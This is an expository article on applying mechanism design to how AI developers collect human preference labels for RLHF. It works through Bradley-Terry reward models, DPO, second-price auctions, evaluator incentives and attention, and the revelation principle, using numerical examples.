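# Mechanism design and the collection of human preferences for fine-tuning AI models

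## How human judgements train a model, and what mechanism design studies

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts an AI model to produce outputs people prefer, using the judgements of people who compare its outputs. Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to set rules for people who have private information and their own interests. It is relevant to fine-tuning because a developer cannot observe what people prefer and has to ask them, and some may have reasons to answer carelessly or untruthfully. Most of the technical literature calls the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the people annotators, labelers or raters. The word "evaluator" covers all of them.

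### From comparisons to a trained model

Pretraining on a very large body of writing teaches a language model only to continue a passage. A model at this stage may continue "What is the capital of Italy?" with another quiz question, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, points out. Developers then train it on example answers that people have written, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and it begins to follow instructions. But good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness nobody can write down the one correct answer, whereas most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give this as the reason for collecting comparisons.

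*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used an influential early version of the method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games, rather than language models. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and said which clip was better. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write a scoring formula.

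For a language model, the developer generates two outputs for the same prompt, from one model or from two. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries held with 21 language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One output is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The evaluator preferred the longer answer. Some interfaces also let evaluators choose a tie or rate how much better the preferred output is, but almost everyone reduces the answer to one output chosen and one rejected, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his 2026 course on the method.

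A large collection of such choices goes into the reward model. This is a second network, often a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a score, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

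P(evaluator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose output A has a score of 2 and output B a score of 1. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the formula predicts that an evaluator will prefer A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The formula is also the logit model of choice familiar to economists, as Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

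Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to estimate unknown scores from known choices. Training adjusts the network to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. In the example, a choice of A adds a penalty of 0.31 and slightly widens the gap between the two scores, while a choice of B adds a penalty of 1.31 and narrows the gap by more. If 73 evaluators in 100 choose A, these adjustments cancel out at a gap of about 1.

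The last step changes the language model itself. It generates outputs for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for its outputs have moved from the original ones, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement. Without it, training can drift towards repetitive or long-winded outputs that score well and that people dislike.

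This objective has an exact solution. The tuned model's probability for an output is the starting probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. For two outputs that start equally likely and whose scores differ by 1, the tuned model produces the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.1. So with a light penalty, the model almost always produces an output that evaluators only moderately prefer. At τ = 0.1, even a gap of 0.1, which corresponds to evaluators splitting 52.5 to 47.5, yields 73%, so anyone who can shift the labels slightly may be able to change the model's behaviour considerably.

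Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model by rearranging that solution to give an output's score. The score equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. A developer can substitute this expression for the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, then fit the language model directly to the evaluators' choices with ordinary supervised training.

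In 2026, developers use human comparisons alongside AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons at much lower cost. They also use rewards that a program checks, such as whether code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls these checked rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Human preferences remain the guide where no answer can be shown to be right, and Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that reasoning models trained on checked rewards still use large amounts of RLHF.

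### An auction with three bids

Mechanism design is the study of which rules would produce a desired result when the people involved know things the designer does not and act in their own interest. In most other branches of economics, economists take the rules of a market as given and study what people will do. The usual first example of mechanism design is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining many people's preferences, also uses this example.

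A seller wants a bicycle to go to whichever of three neighbours values it most. It is worth 60 to Ana, 40 to Ben and 20 to Carla, and each knows only their own figure. The seller asks for sealed bids and announces that the highest bidder will get the bicycle and pay the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the bicycle is worth to them, Ana wins and pays 40, which leaves her 20 better off.

Ana could not do better with another bid. If she bid 50, she would still win and pay 40. If she bid 35, she would lose the bicycle to Ben and miss out on her gain of 20. Ben could beat her by bidding 70, but he would then pay 60 for something worth 40 to him. A person's bid decides only whether they win, and somebody else's bid sets the price, so bidding below or above one's true value cannot help. This is true even if the others bid foolishly or dishonestly. Under the more familiar rule that the winner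 pays their own bid, Ana would want to bid just over 40, and she would have to guess Ben's bid.

In this example, Ana, Ben and Carla are the *participants*. A participant's *type* is everything relevant that the participant knows and the designer doesn't, which here is one number, the value of the bicycle to that person. A *message* is what a participant may send, here a bid. The *outcome rule* turns the messages into a result (the highest bidder gets the bicycle), and the *payment* is what each participant pays or receives. A *mechanism* consists of the permitted messages, the outcome rule and any payments.

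A mechanism is *strategyproof* if honest reporting is at least as good for each participant as any other report, whatever the others do. Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. The second-price auction is strategyproof. It also satisfies *individual rationality*, meaning that taking part leaves nobody worse off than staying away. An honest bidder either pays nothing or pays no more than the item is worth to them.

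*Bayesian incentive compatibility* is a weaker guarantee, under which honest reporting is best on average if the others also report honestly. Suppose only Ana and Ben take part in the auction, and each believes that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The seller asks both for their values, gives the bicycle to whoever reports more, and charges the winner half of that report. If Ben is honest and Ana reports her true value of 60, she has a 60% chance of winning and gaining 30, an average gain of 18. Reporting 50 would give her a 50% chance of gaining 35, and reporting 70 would give her a 70% chance of gaining 25, both of which average 17.5. Honesty is her best policy, but this depends on her beliefs about Ben. If she found out that he was going to report 10, she would report 11 and pay 5.50. A strategyproof mechanism needs no assumptions about what participants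 know or believe about each other, so designers prefer one where possible.

### Preference collection as a mechanism

"Feedback is elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed," Rawat writes, and each part of the auction has a counterpart in the training pipeline.

| Term | Second-price auction | Preference collection |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | A bidder | An evaluator, who may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user |
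| Type | What the item is worth to the bidder | The evaluator's tastes, information and cost of effort |
| Message | A sealed bid | A choice between two outputs, or a rating or ranking |
| Outcome rule | The highest bid wins | Fit a reward model to the labels, then optimise the language model |
| Outcome | Who gets the item | The fine-tuned model |
| Payment | The winner pays the second-highest bid | A wage, a bonus, a charge or nothing |
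| Strategyproof | No bid beats the true value, whatever the others bid | No way of labelling beats honest labelling, whatever the others do |
| Bayesian incentive compatible | Honest bids are best on average if the others bid honestly | Honest labels are best on average if the others label honestly |
| Individual rationality | An honest bidder never ends up with a loss | Taking part is worth the evaluator's time and effort |

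Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this correspondence into mathematics. Each evaluator has a private list of weights on the features of an output, and the weighted sum is the output's score in that evaluator's eyes. The developer hands every evaluator a fixed set of pairs. Honest evaluators choose between the two outputs with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that follow from their own weights; dishonest ones answer as though they had other weights. What an evaluator wants is for the trained model's outputs to score well, on average, by his or her true weights. Training is strategyproof if, for every evaluator i, for every way in which i might misreport and for any fixed labels from the others,

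expected utility of i from the model trained on i's honest labels ≥ expected utility of i from the model trained on i's misreported labels.

Under this definition, honesty is a property of how an evaluator answers in general, so someone who prefers A with probability 73% and happens to choose B once has not lied. In this setting, the developer aims to maximise social welfare, the average of the evaluators' utilities.

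Collecting judgements differs from the auction in several ways. Only one neighbour takes the bicycle home, but all evaluators and other users get the same model, so a person with strong views has a reason to influence it well beyond their own use. Money usually goes from the designer to the participants, whereas in the auction it goes the other way. Many contractors may not care how the model turns out, only about the wage and the tedium of the work. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out payments and assume that evaluators care only about the final model. *Individual rationality* also means different things for different participants. A contractor compares the wage with other work, while a user who has to click on one of two answers gives up a few seconds. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which applies what it calls annotation mechanism design to anonymous users, points out that the developer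 cannot hold them to a contract or give them a performance test.

Developers make these design choices even if they don't think of them as a mechanism. They decide how many evaluators to hire, whom to exclude, how to word the instructions, whether an answer is a single choice, a ranking or free text, and whether to average out disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that existing pipelines settle these matters in strikingly different ways, often without stated reasons. Developers also usually work through a data vendor. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as worth about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while buyer and vendor work out what they want. Lambert adds that people outside the laboratory normally never see the detailed labelling instructions. When a vendor is involved, evaluators' incentives depend partly on its rules for pay and dismissal,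 which the developer may not have written.

### What standard training takes for granted

The fitting procedure treats each label as a draw from the Bradley-Terry formula, with one set of scores for all evaluators. This is a reasonable statistical model if evaluators judge carefully, report what they think, and have preferences that stay consistent from one occasion to the next. Standard training implicitly assumes all three conditions. In their review of research on evaluators with conflicting preferences, Kleine Buening and colleagues note that even this work has mostly assumed that evaluators report honestly.

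Suppose the true gap between two outputs is 1, so that honest and attentive evaluators choose A 73% of the time. If a fifth of the evaluators click at random, A's share drops to 68% and the fitted gap to 0.78. If a fifth instead report the opposite of what they think, the share drops to 64% and the gap to 0.57. The developer cannot distinguish either case from an honest population that likes A a little less by looking at the shares alone. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random. This kind of adjustment deals with carelessness that is constant and favours neither output, but not with evaluators who misreport only on the comparisons they care about, or whose attention fades over a long session.

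Stability is a separate matter, since even an honest and diligent evaluator may have no settled view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the pipeline assumes that a preference exists and that the labelling task captures it. They think this is plausible for many comparisons, particularly when one output is clearly better. They find it much less plausible for judgements about harm, political neutrality or controversial advice, where evaluators may form a view only when asked.

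## What an evaluator privately knows and wants

In the bicycle auction, a bidder's type was one number. An evaluator's type has more to it, since a label may depend on what the evaluator likes, what they know and how hard they find the work. Written out, it has three parts:

type = (r, s, c)

Here r stands for the evaluator's *tastes*, a personal reward function that scores each output by how much the evaluator likes it. The evaluator's *information*, s, is a signal, possibly wrong, about a matter of fact, such as which output is correct or whether one of them could get somebody hurt. *Ability and cost of effort*, c, covers how reliably the evaluator can work out the facts when they try, and how time-consuming and tedious they find it.

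Suppose Nadia, a former nurse, compares two answers to a question about taking ibuprofen for a bad back. Output A is curt, while output B is warm and well organised but gives a daily maximum that she would recognise as too high. She prefers B's style, but she would choose A on medical grounds. She will notice the mistake only if she reads B to the end, which is harder in the fourth hour of a shift than in the first. The developer receives only her choice of A or B, not her reasons for it.

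An evaluator chooses how much attention to give, but how much effort that attention takes is part of her type. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for a company that hires evaluators. Each evaluator picks a quality level η (eta) between 0 and 1, which is the share of comparisons handled with care. Effort rises with η, and the last few percentage points take the most effort. *Users as Annotators* treats the same quantity as a fixed trait of each user. A developer may be able to pay people to change a choice, but can only respond to a trait by selecting the people who have it. Economists call the problem of a hidden choice *moral hazard*.

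### Pay, the model, or both

Two evaluators of the same type may still label differently because they want different things. A simple way to write an evaluator's objective is

utility = value of pay − cost of effort + λ × (average score of the finished model's outputs under r)

where λ (lambda) is the weight that the evaluator puts on how the model turns out. Liu and colleagues include only pay and effort, so λ is zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep only the last term. Strictly speaking, λ is part of the type too, since the developer cannot see it. It is still worth keeping apart, because it determines which kind of dishonesty a developer has to worry about.

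| What is private | What the evaluator wants | The game resembles | Honest labelling means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes | Pay | A paid survey | Stating one's own preference, even if another answer seems likelier to earn a bonus |
| Tastes | A particular model | An election | Stating one's own preference without exaggerating it to pull the result |
| Information | Pay | Hiring an expert | Reporting what one believes to be true, even if most colleagues would answer otherwise |
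| Information | A particular model | Advice from an interested party | Reporting what one believes to be true, even if this moves the model in an unwelcome direction |
| Cost of effort | Pay | A job with no supervisor in the room | Actually reading the outputs before choosing |
| Cost of effort | A particular model | A shared chore | Reading carefully without leaving the work to others |

An evaluator who wants both pay and a particular model has to weigh one against the other. If a false label would change the model in a way worth 50 cents to her, she is better off answering honestly when the label would cost her 80 cents in expected bonuses, but better off giving the false label when it would cost her only 40 cents.

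Rawat lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated evaluators, and adds that the platform's contracting process selects who becomes an evaluator. For example, low pay per comparison may put off people who read slowly and carefully. The developer's choice of contract therefore affects both which types of evaluator it recruits and how they behave.

### Why a label does not reveal the type

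In the model of Liu and colleagues, an evaluator considers a comparison properly with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If proper consideration leads to A with probability p, then

P(A) = η × p + (1 − η) × 0.5

An evaluator who prefers A with probability 0.9 when attentive, but attends only half the time and otherwise picks at random, chooses A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. So does a fully attentive evaluator who prefers A with probability 0.7, and so does one who is certain that A is better but attends to only 40% of comparisons. A thousand more labels of the same kind would not distinguish these three evaluators, because each would choose A about 700 times. *Users as Annotators* gives a similar example, in which a 60% preference with full attention and a 100% preference with 20% attention both lead to A being chosen 60% of the time.

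The right response depends on the evaluator. The half-attentive evaluator sees a gap of 2.20 between the two scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, but standard training would fit a gap of 0.85. The developer could correct for the guessing if it knew how much there was, or find a way to pay for more attention. For the fully attentive evaluator, 0.85 is the correct gap. Applying the correction to this person's labels would turn a mild preference into a strong one, and dismissing the person for inconsistency would throw away good data.

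An evaluator who disagrees with an expert may be careless or may have different tastes, so checking labels against an expert's isn't enough to tell whether the evaluator was careful. Liu and colleagues propose showing evaluators some comparisons twice. They assume that a careful evaluator will nearly always give the same answer again, whereas someone answering at random will do so only half the time. If careful judgements never change, someone who pays attention half the time gives matching answers on 75% of the repeated comparisons, compared with 100% for someone who always pays attention.

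However, the check only works if careful judgements are stable. Suppose the fully attentive evaluator finds the two outputs so close that she chooses afresh each time, with a 70% chance of A. Her two answers will match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A developer who assumed careful judgements were perfectly stable would conclude that she attends to only 16% of comparisons. If the half-attentive evaluator's attention and choice also vary independently from one showing to the next, that person's answers also match 58% of the time, so the check cannot distinguish the two evaluators. Later evidence casts doubt on how settled many judgements are, so this problem matters in practice.

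Pooling labels from many people adds another ambiguity. If 70% of labels favour A, the evaluators may all lean mildly towards A, or seven in ten may always choose A while the rest always choose B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of how machine learning systems combine people's preferences, discusses work by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues, who propose richer feedback, such as comparisons among three outputs, because two-way choices alone may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences. The review also cites work by Shirali and colleagues on finding the single model with the highest average reward across types of evaluator. This may require knowing who gave each label, or at least which type of evaluator did, and developers often lack that information.

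### Which part of the type the developer is asking for

Even an attentive evaluator needs to know what to report. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for evaluators. Under the *extension* model, they answer as the designers would, given time to judge every case. Under the *evidence* model, they help the designers find out facts or what the community thinks. Under the *authority* model, they help decide how the AI system should behave, as members of a group that represents the wider population. Their decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if they disagree.

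Extension requires an unusual kind of information from evaluators, a good idea of what the designers want rather than what the evaluators themselves like. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that fine-tuned language models on human comparisons. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They answered evaluators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

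Evaluators who provide evidence about facts need the relevant information, s, and the ability to obtain it, so it makes sense to hire nurses to check medical answers. Evidence about community opinion can come from people's tastes, as when a representative sample is polled on what they find offensive, or from information, as when a few well-informed people report what others would find offensive. When evaluators are treated as an authority, their own tastes matter, including their views on what a model should be allowed to do. It is then very important that the group is representative, because Coyne finds no other plausible basis for its authority except the designers' consent to be bound by it.

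The same 70:30 split then needs different treatment depending on the role:

- If the evaluators are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can look at the case themselves and overrule either side.
- If they are providing evidence about a fact, disagreement is mostly error, and there is a good case for taking the majority answer. When 11 evaluators are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 92% of the time.
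- If they are providing evidence about community opinion, the split is itself the finding, and replacing it with "A" would destroy the information that the developer wanted.
- If they have authority, the developer needs a fair decision rule. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but a minority that loses every time may have a claim to extra weight.

This also changes what truthful reporting means. Instructions specify the question, and an honest label is the answer that follows from the evaluator's type. Nadia would answer "Which do you prefer?" from her tastes, but "Which best fits company policy?" from her understanding of the policy. If she answered the second question by following her tastes against the policy, she would be misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues define their guarantee in terms of evaluators' own tastes, so it doesn't automatically cover contractors who follow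 somebody else's guidelines.

Many instructions don't specify whose standards evaluators should apply. InstructGPT's evaluators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have taken this as a request for company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If evaluators read it differently, they are answering different questions, and the developer has no record of who answered which. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why evaluators often agree so little. That is a plausible conjecture, but his evidence comes from published descriptions of pipelines, and he calls for experiments on how much the instructions change evaluators' approach.

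He recommends collecting separate judgements on different qualities instead of one overall judgement. The designers would mainly decide on tone, and evaluators would extend the designers' judgement. Questions about medication doses would call for evidence about facts, and questions about offensiveness for evidence about community standards. A representative group would have the authority to decide whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election. This approach costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts in the final model. But an evaluator asked about each quality separately at least has a chance of knowing what an honest answer would be.

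### A reluctant contractor and an unpaid user

Suppose the guidelines tell evaluators to prefer outputs that refer people to a pharmacist over outputs that state a dose. Nadia, an evaluator, thinks this is patronising, but she follows the guidelines and labels a referral as better than a correct and useful answer. Is she being honest?

Under the extension model, an evaluator who dislikes the developer's policy but accurately reports what it favours is being truthful. Her dislike is a private taste that the developer didn't ask about. It would become relevant if she cared enough about the finished model to bend the guidelines, because she would then be misreporting to steer the model. Her tastes may also affect her reports where the guidelines are silent, since she then has to guess what the designers would want, and people's guesses about others may lean towards their own views.

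If the developer later describes the evaluator's labels as a record of what people prefer, they become a false report of her tastes, although she did nothing wrong. Coyne calls this *misattribution* and warns that it can make responsibility for a model's behaviour appear to pass from the designers to the evaluators when the designers have kept control. Anyone who reuses a preference dataset therefore needs the instructions along with the labels.

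A user who clicks a thumbs-up under an answer is harder to fit into the definition. This user has no guidelines and often hasn't even been asked a question. The click could mean that the answer was correct, that it was pleasant to read, or just "thanks". Until the developer specifies what a click means, it makes little sense to call one honest or dishonest. A single thumbs-up also doesn't compare two outputs, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. And since most people can ignore the button, the clicks come from a self-selected group. They may be useful evidence of how satisfied those users are, but those users can't be assumed to represent everyone else.

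ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. Zhongze Cai and Xiaocheng Li study this setting in *Users as Annotators*. Users often have better information than contractors, because they know what they meant by their query and may know the subject. But they may not read both responses carefully, since nobody pays them to. The platform doesn't control what users ask, so it can't test their attention with questions that have known answers. It also can't make anyone judge the same pair twice.

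Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If fully attentive users pick the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attention η picks it with probability 0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5). For one pair of models in their experiments, μ was 0.98, so a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's response 98% of the time and a user with an attention level of 0.2 about 60% of the time. A user's choices over many comparisons are therefore good evidence of how attentive they are. Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each judged 50 pairs. They discarded the 20% who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining labels. Across four experiments with this pair of models, discarding these users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by between one and six percentage points.

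In these simulations, all attentive users had the same tastes, because a single reward model supplied their judgements. Real users' tastes differ, and someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they are shorter, would look careless under this method, so the filter would remove their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users, or taking their prompts into account, when average preferences differ. But the developer would have to find the right groups using data that doesn't separate taste from attention.

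### When evaluators have little stake in the model

Most paid evaluators have little stake in the finished model, so this account may overstate how much they scheme. A contractor may contribute a few thousand labels to a dataset of a million, may never use the model, and would find it hard to trace any change in it to their own work. For such a person λ is close to zero, and the rows of the table in which the evaluator wants a particular model hardly apply.

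This is a good reason not to treat every labelling project as an election, but it makes effort the main private matter. If a company pays $1 per comparison, an evaluator who spends four minutes on each earns $15 an hour, while one who clicks after ten seconds earns $360. With flat pay and no checks, attention doesn't change the pay term in the utility formula, and with λ at zero only the cost of effort remains. Utility is then highest at η = 0, which means guessing every time. Real evaluators often do better because they take pride in their work or fear dismissal, motives that the formula omits.

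Liu and colleagues likewise attribute poor labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise, not bad intentions, and expect people to drift towards random answers if nobody assesses their work. They cite research that puts the noise in many preference datasets above 20%, though some of this may be real disagreement where there is no correct answer. An evaluator with no stake has no reason to work out which output is better or to lie about it. This is why contracts and peer prediction, which pay for effort without a correct answer to check against, matter so much for paid work.

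The assumption that evaluators have little stake in the outcome also becomes less safe as developers seek more representative evaluators. People with strong political or moral views may care how a widely used model handles those subjects, even if they are also working for a wage. An and Du warn that evaluators who understand how training combines labels may have reasons to misreport. Under the authority model, developers give evaluators a say because they represent a public that will have to live with the result, so developers can hardly assume that evaluators don't care about it.

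## The revelation principle and what it does for preference collection

A developer who wants to learn an evaluator's type can ask for a choice, a rating, a ranking or a written comment, and can pay for the answers and combine them in any way. Because these designs can be arbitrarily elaborate, comparing them all seems impractical. Economists avoid this problem with the *revelation principle*, the theorem that any outcome a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a *direct mechanism*, in which the designer asks participants for their types and they answer honestly. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

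### The theorem and its proof

A participant's strategy is a plan that fixes a message for every type the participant might have. Write mᵢ(tᵢ) for the message that participant i sends when i's type is tᵢ, and g for the outcome rule. The outcome is then g(m₁(t₁), …, mₙ(tₙ)). The theorem has two versions, one for each of the two standards of honesty in the auction examples:

- *Dominant strategies.* If each participant's plan is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the others do, then some strategyproof direct mechanism leads to the same outcomes.
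- *Bayesian equilibrium.* If each participant's plan is best on average, given that the others follow theirs, then some Bayesian incentive compatible direct mechanism leads to the same outcomes.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the first version of the revelation principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). Several economists independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium over the following years. One was Roger Myerson, who circulated *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* in 1977 and published it in 1979. He later extended it to cover hidden actions, such as how much effort people make.

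To prove the theorem, imagine that the designer offers to play the old game on everyone's behalf. The designer asks each participant for their type, works out the message that a person of that type would have sent, and feeds it into the old outcome rule. If everybody is honest, the outcome is the same as before. If participant i claims some other type tᵢ′, the designer sends mᵢ(tᵢ′) instead of mᵢ(tᵢ). But i could have sent that message in the old game and had no reason to, because

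utility of i from g(mᵢ(tᵢ), others' messages) ≥ utility of i from g(mᵢ(tᵢ′), others' messages).

In the first version this holds for any messages from the others, and in the second it holds on average over the others' types. Lying to the designer would be like giving the wrong instructions to one's own agent. In his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) says that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

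The auction in which the seller charged the winner half of the reported value applied this. If the winner had to pay their own bid, Ana and Ben would each bid half of what the bicycle was worth to them. A seller who asks for their values and charges the winner half does the halving for them.

### Two evaluators and a slider

Suppose two evaluators, Iris and Jonas, each set a slider from 0 to 10 for how cautious a model should be, and the developer uses the mean. Each has a private ideal setting, which is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Each evaluator's loss is the squared distance between their ideal and the final setting, so someone whose ideal is 3 loses 4 if the final setting is 5.

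Honesty is not an equilibrium here. If Jonas is honest and Iris, with an ideal of 3, enters 3, the setting will be 3 or 5 and she will lose 2 on average. If she enters 1, the setting will be 2 or 4 and she will lose only 1. In equilibrium, both evaluators enter 1 when their ideal is 3 and 9 when it is 7. Jonas's entry still averages 5, so by entering 1 Iris brings the expected setting to exactly 3. Any other entry would move it away from her ideal, and she can do nothing about the spread around it, which comes from Jonas. (In other equilibria one evaluator enters up to a point more throughout and the other the same amount less, but the settings that result are identical.)

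| Ideals | Setting if both are honest | Loss to each | Setting in equilibrium | Loss to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 and 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Suppose the developer replaces the slider with the question "Is your ideal 3 or 7?", and enters 1 for anyone who answers 3 and 9 for anyone who answers 7. Suppose also that Jonas answers honestly and Iris's ideal is 3. If she tells the truth, she loses 4. If she claims 7, the setting will be 5 or 9, and she will lose 20 on average. Honesty is now an equilibrium, as the theorem implies.

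Yet two people whose ideal is 3 still get 1, a model neither of them wants, even though they agree and have both told the truth. The exaggeration that was in their answers is now in the developer's formula. The revelation principle secures honest reports, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

It also does not rule out other equilibria. Suppose Iris always answers 3 and Jonas always answers 7, whatever their ideals. The setting is always 5, each always loses 4, and neither can do better by answering differently. This too is an equilibrium, although their answers contain no information. It was not an equilibrium with the slider, because if Jonas always entered 9, Iris with an ideal of 7 could enter 5 and get exactly 7. *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2024) makes the general point that messages nobody sends in one equilibrium may be needed to eliminate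 others. The principle therefore fails for a designer who insists that every equilibrium lead to the desired outcome. The usual reply, mentioned in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (Conitzer, 2006), is that telling the truth is the most natural equilibrium for people to settle on.

### Finding the best mechanism, or proving that none exists

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a mechanism will be good, but it makes a good one much easier to look for, because the designer only has to consider honest direct mechanisms. For Iris and Jonas, a direct mechanism that treats them alike and uses no chance or payments consists of three numbers: the settings for when both say 3, when they disagree, and when both say 7. The developer can look for the numbers that give the lowest average loss without letting either evaluator gain by lying.

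The best numbers are 3, 5 and 7, the means of the stated ideals. If Iris's ideal is 3, she gets 3 or 5 by being honest and 5 or 7 by lying, so honesty is better for her whatever Jonas says. This rule is strategyproof and reduces each evaluator's average loss from 4 to 2. No rule could do better, because the mean of two ideals minimises the sum of the squared distances. In the original design, evaluators used the slider's extra positions only to exaggerate.

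The solution depends on having only two possible ideals. If 3, 4, 6 and 7 were all equally likely, an evaluator with an ideal of 4 would gain by claiming 3. But the method is general. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, researchers solve for the best direct mechanism and then "translate back" to something more realistic. In this example, two buttons marked "less cautious" and "more cautious" would be enough.

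The theorem can also be used to prove that something cannot be done. Myerson's lecture gives an example in which an object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each value is equally likely, and only the person concerned knows it. Both can gain from a trade unless the values are $80 and $20. A mediator asks for both values and sets a price halfway between them. A seller with a value of $0 makes $10 or $50 by being honest, or $30 on average. By claiming $80, the same seller has a 50% chance of making $90, or $45 on average.

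To give traders a reason to be honest, the mediator must sometimes call off a worthwhile trade when one of them claims to be reluctant. In the best honest mechanism that Myerson finds, a trade between one keen trader and one reluctant trader goes through only five times in six. Such pairs come up half the time, so a worthwhile trade is lost one time in twelve.

By the revelation principle, haggling, sealed offers and several rounds of negotiation can't avoid this loss either, as long as the traders may refuse a deal that would leave them worse off. Likewise, if no honest direct mechanism for collecting preferences reaches a developer's goal, then no arrangement of clicks, sliders, rankings or interviews reaches it in equilibrium. This is why results such as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on voting rules apply so widely.

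All of this rests on four premises:

- *Commitment.* The designer fixes the outcome rule in advance and keeps to it after seeing the reports.
- *Free messages.* Every participant can send every message, and no message costs more than another.
- *Predictable play.* Participants behave as the designer expects, so the designer knows what to do on their behalf.
- *Preferences over outcomes alone.* What people want doesn't depend on how the designer words the question or on which other options are available.

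Evaluators whose answers depend on wording or on the options shown violate the last premise. The other three premises are also problematic in real preference collection. In some cases the theorem is false without the premise, and in others it remains true but gives the developer little help.

### Clicks are not reports of a type

An evaluator who clicks on output A has not reported a reward function, her information or her cost of effort, and it isn't obvious what counts as an honest click. Gibbard faced a similar difficulty with voting. Vlek explains in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard* that Gibbard added to the rules of the game a function that picks out, for each possible preference, the strategy that honestly represents it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition of honest labelling serves the same purpose for evaluators, although a guarantee about reported weights does not automatically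 carry over to labels.

The theorem still holds for clicks. Some direct mechanism can achieve whatever clicks achieve in equilibrium, so impossibility results for direct mechanisms also apply in full to clicks. But a developer limited to clicks cannot build the best direct mechanism if it depends on information that clicks don't reveal. For example, no formula that uses only choices can distinguish the three evaluators who all chose A 70% of the time, even if the best mechanism would treat them differently.

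A single click to choose between two answers sometimes gives a developer enough information. In an example of Rubbini's, bidders value an object at $0, $50 or $100, and the auctioneer will not sell for less than $51. The auctioneer only needs to ask each bidder whether the object is worth more than $50 to them. Rubbini calls this a *quasi-direct mechanism*, one that asks only for the distinctions that affect the outcome. Similarly, a developer who will let the majority decide between two wordings of a medical warning only needs to know which one each evaluator prefers. A developer who wants to maximise social welfare also needs to know how strongly each evaluator prefers it, which a single click doesn't show.

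### Rules that the developer can change afterwards

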